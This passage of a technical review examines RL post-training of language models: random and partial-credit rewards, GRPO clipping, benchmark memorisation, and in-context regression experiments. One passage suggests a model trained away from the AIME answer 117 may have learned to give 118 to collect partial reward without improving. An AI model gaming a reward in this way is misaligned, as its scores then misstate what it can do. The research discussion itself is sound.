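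Changing a few tokens can greatly change a whole solution. If training changes 2% of the tokens in a 1,000-token solution, it changes 20. If the original model gives each new token a probability of 25%, it would produce all 20 about once in a trillion attempts. The chance of a right answer could be much higher, because other solutions may also be correct. But training that only picks among likely tokens could still produce a solution the original model would almost never write.

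This also weakens another argument from Yue and colleagues. They found that trained models' solutions have low perplexity under the original model, meaning the original predicts their tokens well on average. But the 20 unusual choices would raise the perplexity of the 1,000-token solution by less than 3%. Low perplexity therefore shows that the solutions resemble what the original would write, but it is much weaker evidence of how long the original would take to produce them. Yue and colleagues also checked only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

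### Raising and suppressing a target sentence

Most of these studies used whatever coverage already existed or inferred it afterwards. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied it in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. The target behaviour was producing an exact film quotation, "life is like a box of chocolates you never know what youre gonna get". Because only this string counted, the researchers could estimate its probability by sampling 10,000 texts and counting how often it appeared.

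The researchers tested three versions of each of four Qwen models. The first was unmodified. They fine-tuned the second on film quotations, a fifth of which were the target quotation, and this made the target more probable. For the third, they ran the training in reverse to suppress the target. Under the all-or-nothing reward, a text earned nothing unless it contained the whole target quotation, and extra words reduced its reward.

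Every raised version learned the quotation, starting at between 8% and 43% and finishing at 92.5% or more. All the suppressed versions stayed at zero. Among the unmodified models, Qwen2-7B had a starting probability of about 3.5%. It made no visible progress for about 40 training steps, then rose quickly to 99.9%. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5%, and Clay and colleagues write that it failed entirely.

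They report sampling eight answers per prompt in another experiment in the same paper. With eight here too, the chance of at least one success in a group is

1 − (1 − 0.035)⁸ ≈ 25% for Qwen2-7B

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁸ ≈ 4% for Qwen3-1.7B

If each step used one such group, Qwen2-7B would have had about 11 successes in the first 40 steps, compared with one or two for Qwen3-1.7B. An early success makes later ones more likely, which could explain why Qwen2-7B's curve was flat for a long time before it climbed.

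But 0.5% isn't a clear threshold. A table in the paper shows Qwen3-1.7B rising from 0.5% to 10.0% during training, so it had learned something, and with a longer run it might have learned to produce the quotation reliably. The two models also differ in size and generation, so comparing versions of the same model is fairer. A version of Qwen3-1.7B that started at 14% reached 98.7%. Size alone didn't help, since the largest model, Qwen3-8B, never produced the quotation before training and didn't learn it.

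### Partial credit

Clay and colleagues then replaced the all-or-nothing reward with a dense one, which gives partial credit. It uses the edit distance D, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the model's text into the target:

reward = max(0, 1 − D/n)

n is the length of the longer of the two texts. The quotation has 68 characters, so a model that writes only "life is like a box of chocolates" needs 36 insertions and earns 1 − 36/68, or 0.47. The strict reward would give it nothing.

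They also tried both kinds of reward on a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The task is to count the pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y), so either 4x = 3y, which gives 51 pairs, or 3x = −2y, which gives 67. Both lists contain (0, 0), so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117. For the dense reward, a language model with 32 billion parameters checked each solution for five milestones, including the factoring and the subtraction of the repeated pair. Later milestones earned more, up to 0.6 in total. An answer of 118, which comes from counting (0, 0) twice, also earned 0.6, and 117 earned 1.

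The table gives the probability of success, in per cent, before and after training.

| Task and model | Before | All-or-nothing reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | over 98 |
| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 48.8 |
| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.0 |
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.9 | 10.2 | 92.2 |
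| AIME problem, same model, raised | 26.6 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| AIME problem, same model, suppressed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Partial credit helped where successes were rare. Clay and colleagues report that, after dense training, some solutions to the AIME problem followed valid routes different from the one they had taught the raised version. They conclude that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that the original model has almost no chance of producing, and that its apparent limits come from sparse rewards.

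The first part goes further than their results. The behaviours taught with dense reward had starting probabilities of 0.3 to 4%, which are low but high enough to expect a success within a few hundred attempts. Wherever the measured prior was zero, dense reward failed as well. But the true rate in those cases may not be zero. With no success in n attempts, it is probably below 3/n, a rule that Wang and colleagues use for their own cut-off. That upper limit is 0.03% for the quotation but 2.3% for the suppressed AIME version, which was tested with only 128 samples.

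The average reward of that suppressed version climbed to about 0.6 under the dense scheme, which Clay and colleagues interpret as partial relearning. But the answer 118 receives exactly 0.6, so the model, which had been trained away from 117, may have settled on 118 instead. It would then have learned to collect partial credit without getting closer to the right answer. Partial credit had a similar but milder drawback for the quotation. A text with one wrong character out of 68 receives nearly full reward, and the raised models matched the exact string less often with dense reward than with strict reward.

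### Random rewards on narrow and broad prompts

To test what effect remains when the reward contains no information, Clay and colleagues gave every answer a random score between 0 and 1 and varied the training prompts. The narrow condition used 100 mathematics prompts. The broad condition used 10,000 prompts, drawn from everyday chatbot conversations for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from a mix of mathematics, programming and instructions for OLMo 3.

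Qwen's mathematics scores rose with the narrow prompts, but with the broad ones they hardly changed on one test and fell on another. OLMo lost ability with both kinds of prompt. In an instruction-tuned version of OLMo, school mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following all collapsed after about 400 steps with broad prompts. Narrow prompts mainly reduced its mathematical ability, with accuracy on GSM8K falling from 86% to about 32%. General knowledge fell only from 65% to 62%, and instruction following from 79% to 77%.

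Clay and colleagues attribute this to sampling. Likely answers come up more often, so random scores reward them more often. Repeating a few prompts then concentrates the model on the answers it was already likely to give, which helps if those are usually correct. On broad prompts, random scores reward almost any answer, and the model's output becomes less predictable.

The explanation that training only strengthens a model's most likely answers fits Qwen better than OLMo. OLMo got 86% of school problems right, so it should have kept most of that accuracy, but it lost more than half. The two conditions also differ in the number of prompts and their subject, so the experiment can't show which difference matters. Other teams have proposed different causes for Qwen's gains. In studies of redirection, then, a change in scores after training doesn't prove that the reward conveyed an objective.

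### Coverage and the information in the reward

On the AIME problem, raising the model's starting probability (its coverage) from 3.9% to 26.6% raised its final score under the strict reward from 10.2% to 85.9%. Switching to the dense reward without changing the starting probability raised the score from 10.2% to 92.2%. The better reward therefore helped about as much as a sevenfold increase in coverage. This similarity could easily be an accident, since it comes from one problem with 128 samples per score.

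Coverage doesn't determine how much training a model needs, even when the reward is strict. The AIME model started at 3.9% and stalled, while Qwen2-7B started slightly lower on the quotation and learned it almost perfectly. Every successful text contains the same quotation, so rewarding one makes the same words more likely in later attempts. Correct solutions to the AIME problem can take different routes and contain irrelevant steps, and a reward for the final answer reinforces everything in the solution, including those steps.

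Counting bits helps to explain why coverage and reward can partly replace each other. An all-or-nothing score on an attempt that succeeds with probability p conveys at most

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 0.22 bits at a prior of 3.5%, 0.05 bits at 0.5%, and nothing at zero. Coverage thus limits how much the model can find out about its objective from each attempt. A graded score can take many values and tells attempts apart even when all of them fail, so it can convey more at the same coverage. It still has to point the right way, as the zeros in the dense column show.

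The extra information comes from whoever writes the graded reward. The five milestones contain a good part of the solution to the AIME problem, so a fair account would count them as part of the statement of the objective. The search needs fewer attempts partly because researchers who already knew the answer did some of the work.

This makes reinforcement learning with strict rewards a biased test of target-neutrality. Even a perfectly neutral learner would take longer to find a rare behaviour than a common one if its only information about the objective came from occasional successes. The reuse reading predicts that redirecting a model will take much more training when coverage is low, but this follows from the search itself and would appear under either reading. Qwen3-8B would almost certainly repeat the film quotation if a user typed it into the prompt and asked for it back, although the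 quotation had not appeared in 10,000 samples and training with either reward had failed to produce it.

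## Random rewards that improved mathematics scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training with random rewards greatly improved the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a popular research model and a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics. Rewards decided by a coin toss contain no information about the objective, so the model can't have learned the objective from them. The researchers trained the model with GRPO for 300 steps and changed only the rule for giving rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 advanced problems, and it solved 49.4% of them before training.

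| Answers that earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers matching one of the model's own wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Each answer with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer with a result in a box | 13.8 |

Only the coin toss is free of information about the task. Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding wrong answers can still help, because many of them are close to the right value and the model has to produce a readable result to match them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic scoring, describe how much information a faulty reward retains as

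J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that earn a reward and ρ⁻ is the share of right answers that don't. For a fair coin both are one half, so J is zero. A reward can be very noisy and still be informative. In one experiment they cite, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions still let Qwen2.5-7B climb from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips.

Random rewards rarely helped models from other families. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, although correct rewards did improve the OLMo models. The reward contained the same amount of information for every family, so the difference in results must come from how the models differed before this training.

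### Solutions written as Python

Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code, although the model could not run the code and had to write the output itself. It got 60.9% of these answers right. For answers in ordinary language, the paper gives accuracies of both 28% and 35%, but only 28% fits the overall score of 49.4%. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

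If answers with code stayed 60.9% accurate, that shift alone would raise the overall score to about 59.5%, roughly half of the 21.4-point gain. Shao and colleagues also tested the effect of code without training, by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." The score rose by 15 points to 64.4%, compared with the 21.4-point gain from training. The same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so a method that strengthens a model's existing habits would help only if those habits suit the task.

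Greater use of code can't fully explain the gains. Rewarding boxed results no longer improved scores when the researchers limited the reward to answers without Python, but rewarding wrong answers still improved MATH-500 scores under the same restriction. They think that training also reduced other faults, such as repetition. With correct rewards, the share of answers with code rose at first, then fell as the model became more accurate in ordinary language. Training on correct rewards therefore seems to have taught the model something beyond using Python more often.

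### How clipping could strengthen a habit

Random rewards shouldn't strengthen any habit on average, because GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. If most of the rewarded answers use Python, so do most of the penalised ones, and their effects should cancel. Shao and colleagues propose that the effects don't cancel because of clipping, a safeguard that limits how far one batch of answers can change the model.

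GRPO can update the parameters several times on the same batch. For each token in an answer, R is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. A is the answer's advantage, its score relative to the group, as in the formula for GRPO given earlier. Training tries to raise

min(R · A, clip(R, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

where clip replaces any R below 0.8 with 0.8 and any R above 1.2 with 1.2. Once a rewarded token has become more than 1.2 times as likely, raising its probability further no longer increases this quantity, so the upward push stops. Similarly, the downward push on a penalised token stops once R is below 0.8. With random rewards, A is positive as often as negative and averages zero for every token, which gives the following pushes.

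| R | If the answer was rewarded | If it was penalised | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Up | None | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Up | Down | None |
| Above 1.2 | None | Down | Down |

Clipping therefore pulls each token's probability back towards its old value, but it affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token with an old probability of 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02 before clipping pushed it down, which is impossible, so clipping can only push it up, when it falls below 0.68. Clipping pushes a token with an old probability of 0.02 down once it exceeds 0.024. Over many updates, likely tokens can gain probability more easily than unlikely ones, and the model increasingly favours the tokens it already favoured.

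To test this, the researchers removed clipping in three ways, including making only one update per batch so that R stayed at 1. The average probability of the model's tokens had risen with clipping but stayed roughly constant without it. Scores also no longer improved reliably, though some runs without clipping did improve by chance. Shao and colleagues offered the clipping explanation as a conjecture in the first version of the paper, but they present the bias as a finding in the abstract of the 2026 revision.

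Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the training several times and got nearly the opposite result. Their runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping sometimes got worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. The model's entropy fell with clipping, meaning its choices became more predictable, and rose without it. Scores could improve in both cases, so greater predictability can't explain all the gains.

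Chen and colleagues also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than their runs because it compares sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the ordinary part points in no consistent direction, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of updates. If a correction one seventeenth as large always pointed the same way, its total would be equally large after about 17², or roughly 300, updates. But clipping can't be necessary for the gains if they also appear without it. Clipping may make the gains more regular in some setups, which would fit both sets of runs.

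### Memorised problems

MATH-500 is older than Qwen2.5, and its problems and solutions are on the web. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models had already seen the problems by giving them only the first 60% of each one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a version of LiveMathBench released after Qwen2.5, neither model completed any of the problems.

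Random rewards might therefore help the model recall answers it has stored. Results from the AIME competition fit this idea. When given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest for a fifth of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, random rewards raised its score on the 2024 problems by 10.2 points. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than all the models tested, rewards not based on correct answers changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and rewards for correct answers did clearly better. These differences are rough because each year has only 30 problems.

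Wu and colleagues generated long arithmetic expressions from random numbers, so no model could have memorised them. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these expressions, but random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from memorisation and not from general mathematical strength. But this test doesn't justify ruling out mathematical strength, because evaluating a long expression to many decimal places requires exact calculation, and writing a program without running it may help less there than on a competition problem. The failure of random rewards here is therefore compatible with both the memory and the habit explanations.

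In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the stored answers inside the network. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on rewards for wrong answers, it became better at predicting the correct answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text, including the question. Llama and OLMo became worse at predicting both. To find where the correct answer came from, the researchers copied internal activity from the trained Qwen model into the original, layer by layer. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall and that later layers adjust to the result. They could raise or lower performance on the tests they consider memorised by strengthening or weakening particular neurons.

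These interventions show that the neurons affect the answers, but more evidence is needed to show that the model is recalling memorised answers. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so a question that the model solved by switching to Python would also count. They chose MinervaMath as one of their two main tests of memorisation because its scores had changed so much. But Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of MinervaMath problems when given the first 60% of each. Either the model had memorised those answers without the questions, or much of the gain on that test had another cause.

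Memory and habit may also work together. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it couldn't do by reciting stored answers. When they retold the same problems as different stories, it stopped writing code. Familiar wording may therefore trigger a method rather than an answer. The model would still be reusing what it learned from its pretraining data, but in a somewhat more general way.

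### Gains in stronger models

Chen and colleagues argue that whether random rewards improve a model depends on how good it already is at the task, regardless of its family. They used random rewards to train a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already been trained on solutions from DeepSeek's R1. Without clipping, its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, though training broke down around step 150. The model also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model that may have been trained on the test problems, did not make similar gains.

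This shows that the effect isn't limited to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out memorisation, since Chen and colleagues say that both the original Llama and its teacher show signs of having seen MATH-500. The result for the small Qwen model conflicts with that of Shao and colleagues, who found that the model improved with random rewards after about 100 steps.

To explain why strength might matter, Chen and colleagues count how much useful reward the coin toss destroys. Suppose that n of the G answers in a group are correct. Accurate scoring would give the correct answers a total advantage of n(1 − n/G), before dividing by the standard deviation. Random scoring gives them zero on average, so the expected loss is

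n(G − n) ÷ G

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The variance shrinks in proportion, which would explain why training is smoother for strong models. But the formula is symmetric, so a model with 2 correct answers also loses 1.75. Random rewards give correct answers no net encouragement in any of these cases, so the calculation can explain why they do less damage to strong models but not why they improve them.

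### Identical answers and identical coin tosses

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the model being trained from the effect of the answers it was trained on. They used two checkpoints, or saved versions, of OLMo-2-7B. The early one came from the end of its main pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens. The later one had trained on 5 billion more, from a mixture with more high-quality and task-focused text. Each checkpoint generated a set of answers, and the researchers trained both checkpoints on each set, with the same random rewards and identical starting adapters. They repeated every combination 16 times and tested the trained models on newly generated arithmetic word problems.

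| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Score before | Mean gain, in points | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Early | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Early | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set. Something in the checkpoint itself made it easier to improve. Both checkpoints received the same answers and rewards, so neither the quality of the answers nor luck in the rewards can explain the difference. Memorised test items can't explain it either, because the problems were new.

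The 80% is striking because the training answers came from the early checkpoint, which solved only 2.5% of the test problems. But it is the best of 16 runs, and a developer who trained only once would expect an improvement of 4.5 points. Picking the best run also requires knowing the correct answers, though choosing among 16 runs conveys at most four bits of information. Small, nearly aimless changes to the parameters were sometimes enough to bring out a skill that the checkpoint rarely used.

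The prompts also mattered. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained a checkpoint from later in the same stage on questions made of random tokens. When each prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised the score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The researchers also prove that a random reward contains no information about which answers are correct, and that training would be the same under any other rule for correctness. The model and its prompts must therefore determine the direction of any improvement.

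This suggests that random rewards can be used as a probe. If a model improves under them, it already had a way to do the task, and the prompt was enough to bring it out. Mao and colleagues compared random with correct rewards at many points in OLMo-2's training. After 34 billion tokens, neither helped. At the end of the main pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards added 4.3. Five billion tokens later, random rewards added 26.8 points, though four of the eight runs accounted for most of this. Across the twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the average change with random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

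Those results fit the reuse reading, because random rewards produced large gains only after OLMo-2 had trained on more task-focused text. They are less clearly evidence against target-neutrality, because the prompts stated the objective and it was a familiar one. A better test would be to request answers in base 9 and check whether random rewards still help. If the reuse reading is right, they should help much less, even though the prompts specify the base.

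### Controls for a claim of cheap redirection

The experiments suggest a simple control for measuring how much it takes to redirect a model: repeat the training with random rewards. Shao and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on a single correctly labelled problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 26.0 points. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, only 4.6 fewer. Without the control, the whole gain might be credited to the one example. Training with the full set of correct labels raised the score only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. These differences don't measure exactly what the labels taught, because correct rewards may improve the model by a different route, as the changing share of Python answers suggests.

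A control run also needs repeating, because Mao and colleagues' runs with random rewards ended with such different results. It should use the same prompts as the main experiment, because Clay and colleagues found that the effect of random rewards depends on how broad the prompts are.

The measured gain also depends on how the untrained model is tested. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower on MATH-500 when they put the questions in its official chat format, and that much of the apparent gain from training only returned it to its score without that format. In Shao and colleagues' tests, even a prompt of meaningless placeholder text improved the untrained model's score significantly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. They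 argue that training should at least beat ordinary few-shot prompting, which requires no training.

Testing several model families guards against mistaking one family's behaviour for a general property of pretrained models. Shao and colleagues tested ten models with two published methods that need few or no labels. The methods consistently worked on Qwen models but often did nothing for the others. A test that is newer than the model, or newly generated, guards against memorised answers. The thirteen-parameter update from Morris and colleagues needs these checks because its main result comes from a Qwen2.5 model and GSM8K, a test published in 2021.

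## Models whose pretraining data was chosen by the experimenter

Some researchers choose the pretraining data themselves, leave something out, and then measure how hard it is to redirect the model to an objective that requires it. When the pretraining data is unknown, someone who argues that redirection reuses existing skills can always suggest that the data contained the needed skill. Choosing the data removes this doubt.

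The result depends on whether the experimenter leaves facts or skills out of the pretraining data. No model, however capable, could work out a fact such as a stranger's telephone number, so both readings predict that it will fail without being given the number. If a skill is missing, target-neutrality predicts that stating the objective is enough, while the reuse reading predicts that the model needs practice. The best test therefore gives the model every fact it needs and withholds only the practice.

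### Two predictors for linear regression

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers on nothing but linear regression. Each task was a list w of eight weights. To make an example, the researchers drew eight random inputs x and calculated

y = w·x + noise

where w·x multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. A sequence contained 16 examples from one task. The model had to predict each y from its x and the examples before it, without ever seeing w. This is few-shot prompting with numbers instead of words.

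The researchers set the number of different pretraining tasks, M, at values up to about a million. They drew every task's weights from the same bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. Inputs and noise were new each time, so the same task could appear thousands of times, but never in the same sequence. After pretraining, they tested the model on new tasks from the same distribution and compared its predictions with those of two formulas.

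The first formula is the best possible predictor for the M training tasks. It checks how well each training task fits the examples in the prompt, then averages the tasks' weights:

ŵ = Σᵢ cᵢ·wᵢ, with cᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Eᵢ is the sum of task i's squared errors on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25 in the main experiments. The second formula is ridge regression, the best possible predictor when w can be any list from the bell-shaped distribution:

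ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X and y hold the inputs and outputs of the examples so far, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression finds the weights that best fit these examples, with a slight penalty on large weights, and does not use the training tasks.

The difference is easier to see with one weight instead of eight, in a case where pretraining contained only two tasks, with slopes of 1 and −1, and the prompt comes from a new task with a slope of 2. The first example is x = 1, y = 2. A slope of 1 gives an error of 1 and a slope of −1 gives an error of 3, so the first formula assigns practically all the probability to the slope of 1 and estimates 1. More examples of the same kind will never move the estimate closer to 2. Ridge regression estimates 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6 after one example and 8 ÷ 4.25 = 1.88 after four. The first formula therefore does only task recognition, while ridge regression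 can learn a new task.

### The task-diversity threshold

With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the transformers' errors closely matched those of the first formula. The transformers did very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, they behaved more like ridge regression.

To locate the change, Raventós and colleagues kept the number of tasks fixed and gave the model more sequences from each. With up to about 16,000 tasks, the extra practice made the model more specialised in those tasks, as one would expect. From about 33,000 tasks on, it brought the model closer to ridge regression, on new tasks as well as old ones. The task-diversity threshold is the point between these numbers where the effect reverses. A model trained on slightly more tasks than the threshold performed as well as ridge regression even on tasks far from any in its training.

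Above the threshold, the model predicted its own training tasks less well than the first formula would have. Pretraining therefore produced a more general competence than its objective rewarded. This is good evidence for a limited kind of target-neutrality, because ridge regression treats pretraining tasks and new tasks identically. The model needed no more examples for a new task than for a familiar one with similar weights.

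Too little training doesn't seem to explain why the model generalised instead of memorising the tasks. In the basic setup, it was trained on each task roughly 4,000 to 8,000 times when the number of tasks was near the threshold. The researchers also trained a smaller model for four times as long, and its threshold stayed at about 2,900 tasks. The larger model did better on new tasks than a version of the first formula with the best possible amount of blurring, so it wasn't simply relying on a blurred memory of the training tasks.

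The smaller model's lower threshold suggests that capacity matters, perhaps because a network with less room to memorise tasks learns a general method sooner. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) distinguishes two thresholds. The first depends on speed, because memorising takes longer as the number of tasks grows, while the general method takes about the same time to form. On this account, the change can appear to depend on which method forms first in some experiments and on limited capacity in others. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that more varied tasks consistently moved transformers from memorising to generalising across several settings, including one about balls and urns.

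The number of training tasks needed also grew slowly. It roughly doubled each time Raventós and colleagues doubled the number of weights in each task, from 8 to 16 and then to 32, although the space of possible tasks grew exponentially. Training on a modest sample of tasks therefore made the model competent at far more of them. They suggest that language models might likewise solve many tasks that differ greatly from their training text, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how to count the tasks in a collection of text.

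The paper overstates the novelty of its test tasks by calling them "fundamentally new". Each is a linear regression with weights from the same distribution as in pretraining. The model had already been trained on the method and only had to infer eight new weights from the examples. A defender of reuse can accept all of this and say that the model reused its skill at linear regression.

Even ridge regression isn't neutral between all slopes, because it pulls estimates towards zero. With one weight and noiseless examples that all have x = 1, the estimate after n examples falls short of the true slope by a fraction of 0.25 ÷ (n + 0.25). Getting within 0.1 of the true slope takes 5 examples for a slope of 2 and 25 for a slope of 10. The 20 extra examples are needed to overcome the expectation that slopes are small, since a slope of 10 would practically never occur in the pretraining distribution.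 Kossen and colleagues' reversed labels seem to have required extra examples for a similar reason. A model can therefore be capable of learning every target in a family and still need more evidence for the unlikely ones.

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) tested transformers on regression tasks from a region left out of pretraining. It represents each task's regression weights as a point on a sphere. Training tasks came from a cap around one pole, and test tasks came from near the opposite pole. Transformers trained on a narrow cap learned a specialised method that failed elsewhere. When the cap extended at least about 120° from its pole, transformers learned a method that worked over the whole sphere. This threshold stayed about the same regardless of the number of weights. Whether the transformers generalised depended on how widely the training tasks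 were spread as well as how many there were.

### Functions outside the training families

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, asked what happens when the new task needs a different kind of function. They trained transformers with 9.5 million parameters on about a billion sequences each, with a new function for every sequence. In one experiment, the functions were linear with 20 inputs, and either all of the inputs or only two affected the output.

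A model trained on an even mixture of the two families did nearly as well on each as a model trained on that family alone. It could therefore identify the family from the examples and adjust its predictions, with almost no extra examples. But models trained on only one family did poorly on the other, even though both families are linear.

In the next experiment, a model trained on both straight lines and cosine waves of a single input could continue either from a few examples. The researchers then tested it on examples from a weighted sum of a line and a wave. If one dominated, the model treated the sum as a member of that family and made reasonable predictions. When both contributed substantially, its predictions were erratic and poorly supported by the examples.

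Waves of unusual frequency gave a similar result. The training frequencies averaged 1, and at most about 100 of the billion sequences would have had a frequency above 5 or below 0.01. The model handled uncommon frequencies but failed on those almost absent from pretraining.

The model fails on sums because it lacks a skill. The prompt supplied the information about the function, and the model could already handle lines and waves separately, but it had never been trained to add them. The reuse reading predicts this failure. Similarly, a language model could apply single string functions but couldn't chain them until Yuan and colleagues trained it on pairs.

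The contrast with the regression experiments may come from what each team varied. Raventós and colleagues trained models on up to a million tasks from one family, while Yadlowsky and colleagues trained theirs on unlimited functions from each family, but only two families at a time. If there is also a threshold for the number of families, two is probably far below it, and a model trained on thousands of families might learn a general way to combine them. Neither team tested this. Web text contains many kinds of task, so a large language model could be above such a threshold, but no existing measurement would show it.

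Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to bring their experiment closer to language by turning the numbers into tokens, but they couldn't get the model to train properly. They also didn't retrain their models on sums of lines and waves, so we know that prompting wasn't enough, but not whether training on a hundred sums or a million would have taught the skill.

### Python for a model of 1930

A language model can also lack knowledge of a subject because of when its training text was written. According to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026), Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English text. The project's model page from talkie-lm also lists a modern counterpart with the same architecture and amount of training computation.

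*Introducing talkie* reports tests of paired old-text and modern models on HumanEval, measured by pass@100. Each prompt contained randomly chosen Python functions as examples. In one success, the prompt included a function that encodes a message with a shift of 5, and the model wrote the required decoder by changing "+ 5" to "- 5". According to AI Beat (2026), the model could write only one-line programs or small modifications.

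Hernandez and colleagues' web text may have contained traces of Python. The model trained on books and newspapers from before 1931 got everything it knew about Python from the prompt, unless misdated text slipped into the collection. Some of the ability it gained from those old texts did carry over to Python.

The successes were small, though, and the decoder drew on familiar ideas. Shift ciphers and the use of subtraction to undo addition are both far older than computers. The failures are harder to interpret. Any reader would have to be told Python's notational conventions, and a few example functions show only some of them. A low score on HumanEval therefore combines the effects of not knowing those conventions and lacking programming skill.

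### How much exposure reinforcement learning needs

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled both kinds of gap with artificial word problems. They wrote each problem by turning a diagram of arithmetic operations into a story, so the same calculation could be about animals in zoos or schools in cities. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of these problems, and counted an answer as correct only if the final number and every step were right.

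In the main test of exposure, pretraining included zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations. The school problems in pretraining had only two operations and made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data. Reinforcement learning then used about 200,000 problems with up to 20 operations, half about zoos and half about schools. When school problems had made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to extend the model's ability to them. At 1%, it succeeded even on school problems with 20 operations.

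The 1% figure depended on what the school problems contained and on which problems reinforcement learning used. In another experiment, school problems made up only 0.1% of the pretraining data but covered the full range of 2 to 20 operations. Reinforcement learning then improved performance on them substantially, even when it used only zoo problems. In a third experiment, school problems made up 1% of the pretraining data but again had only two operations. Reinforcement learning hardly helped when at most 1% of its problems were about schools, but it raised pass@128 on school problems by more than 76 points when 10% were. If the shares refer to tokens, 1% is also a large amount of text, about 100 million tokens.

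The model probably lacked mostly facts about the school problems. The arithmetic was the same as in the zoo problems, which the model had practised at every length. But a model with no exposure to the school stories had never learned how they were worded. The stories also leave some relations unstated, such as that a city's total number of schools includes its elementary, high and medical schools. Reinforcement learning could hardly teach such facts if pretraining hadn't covered them. Fine-tuning on some worked school problems might have taught them quickly, but Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the two methods.

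The experiment on longer problems is a better test of skill. This time pretraining covered all the stories but only problems with 2 to 10 operations, so the model knew the facts but had no practice with long calculations. Before reinforcement learning, the model sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost never solved those with 15 to 20. Reinforcement learning on the 11–14 range also raised pass@128 on the 15–20 range. When the training problems had 17 to 20 operations, rewards stagnated. On problems of familiar length, no choice of training problems raised pass@128, although first-attempt accuracy improved.

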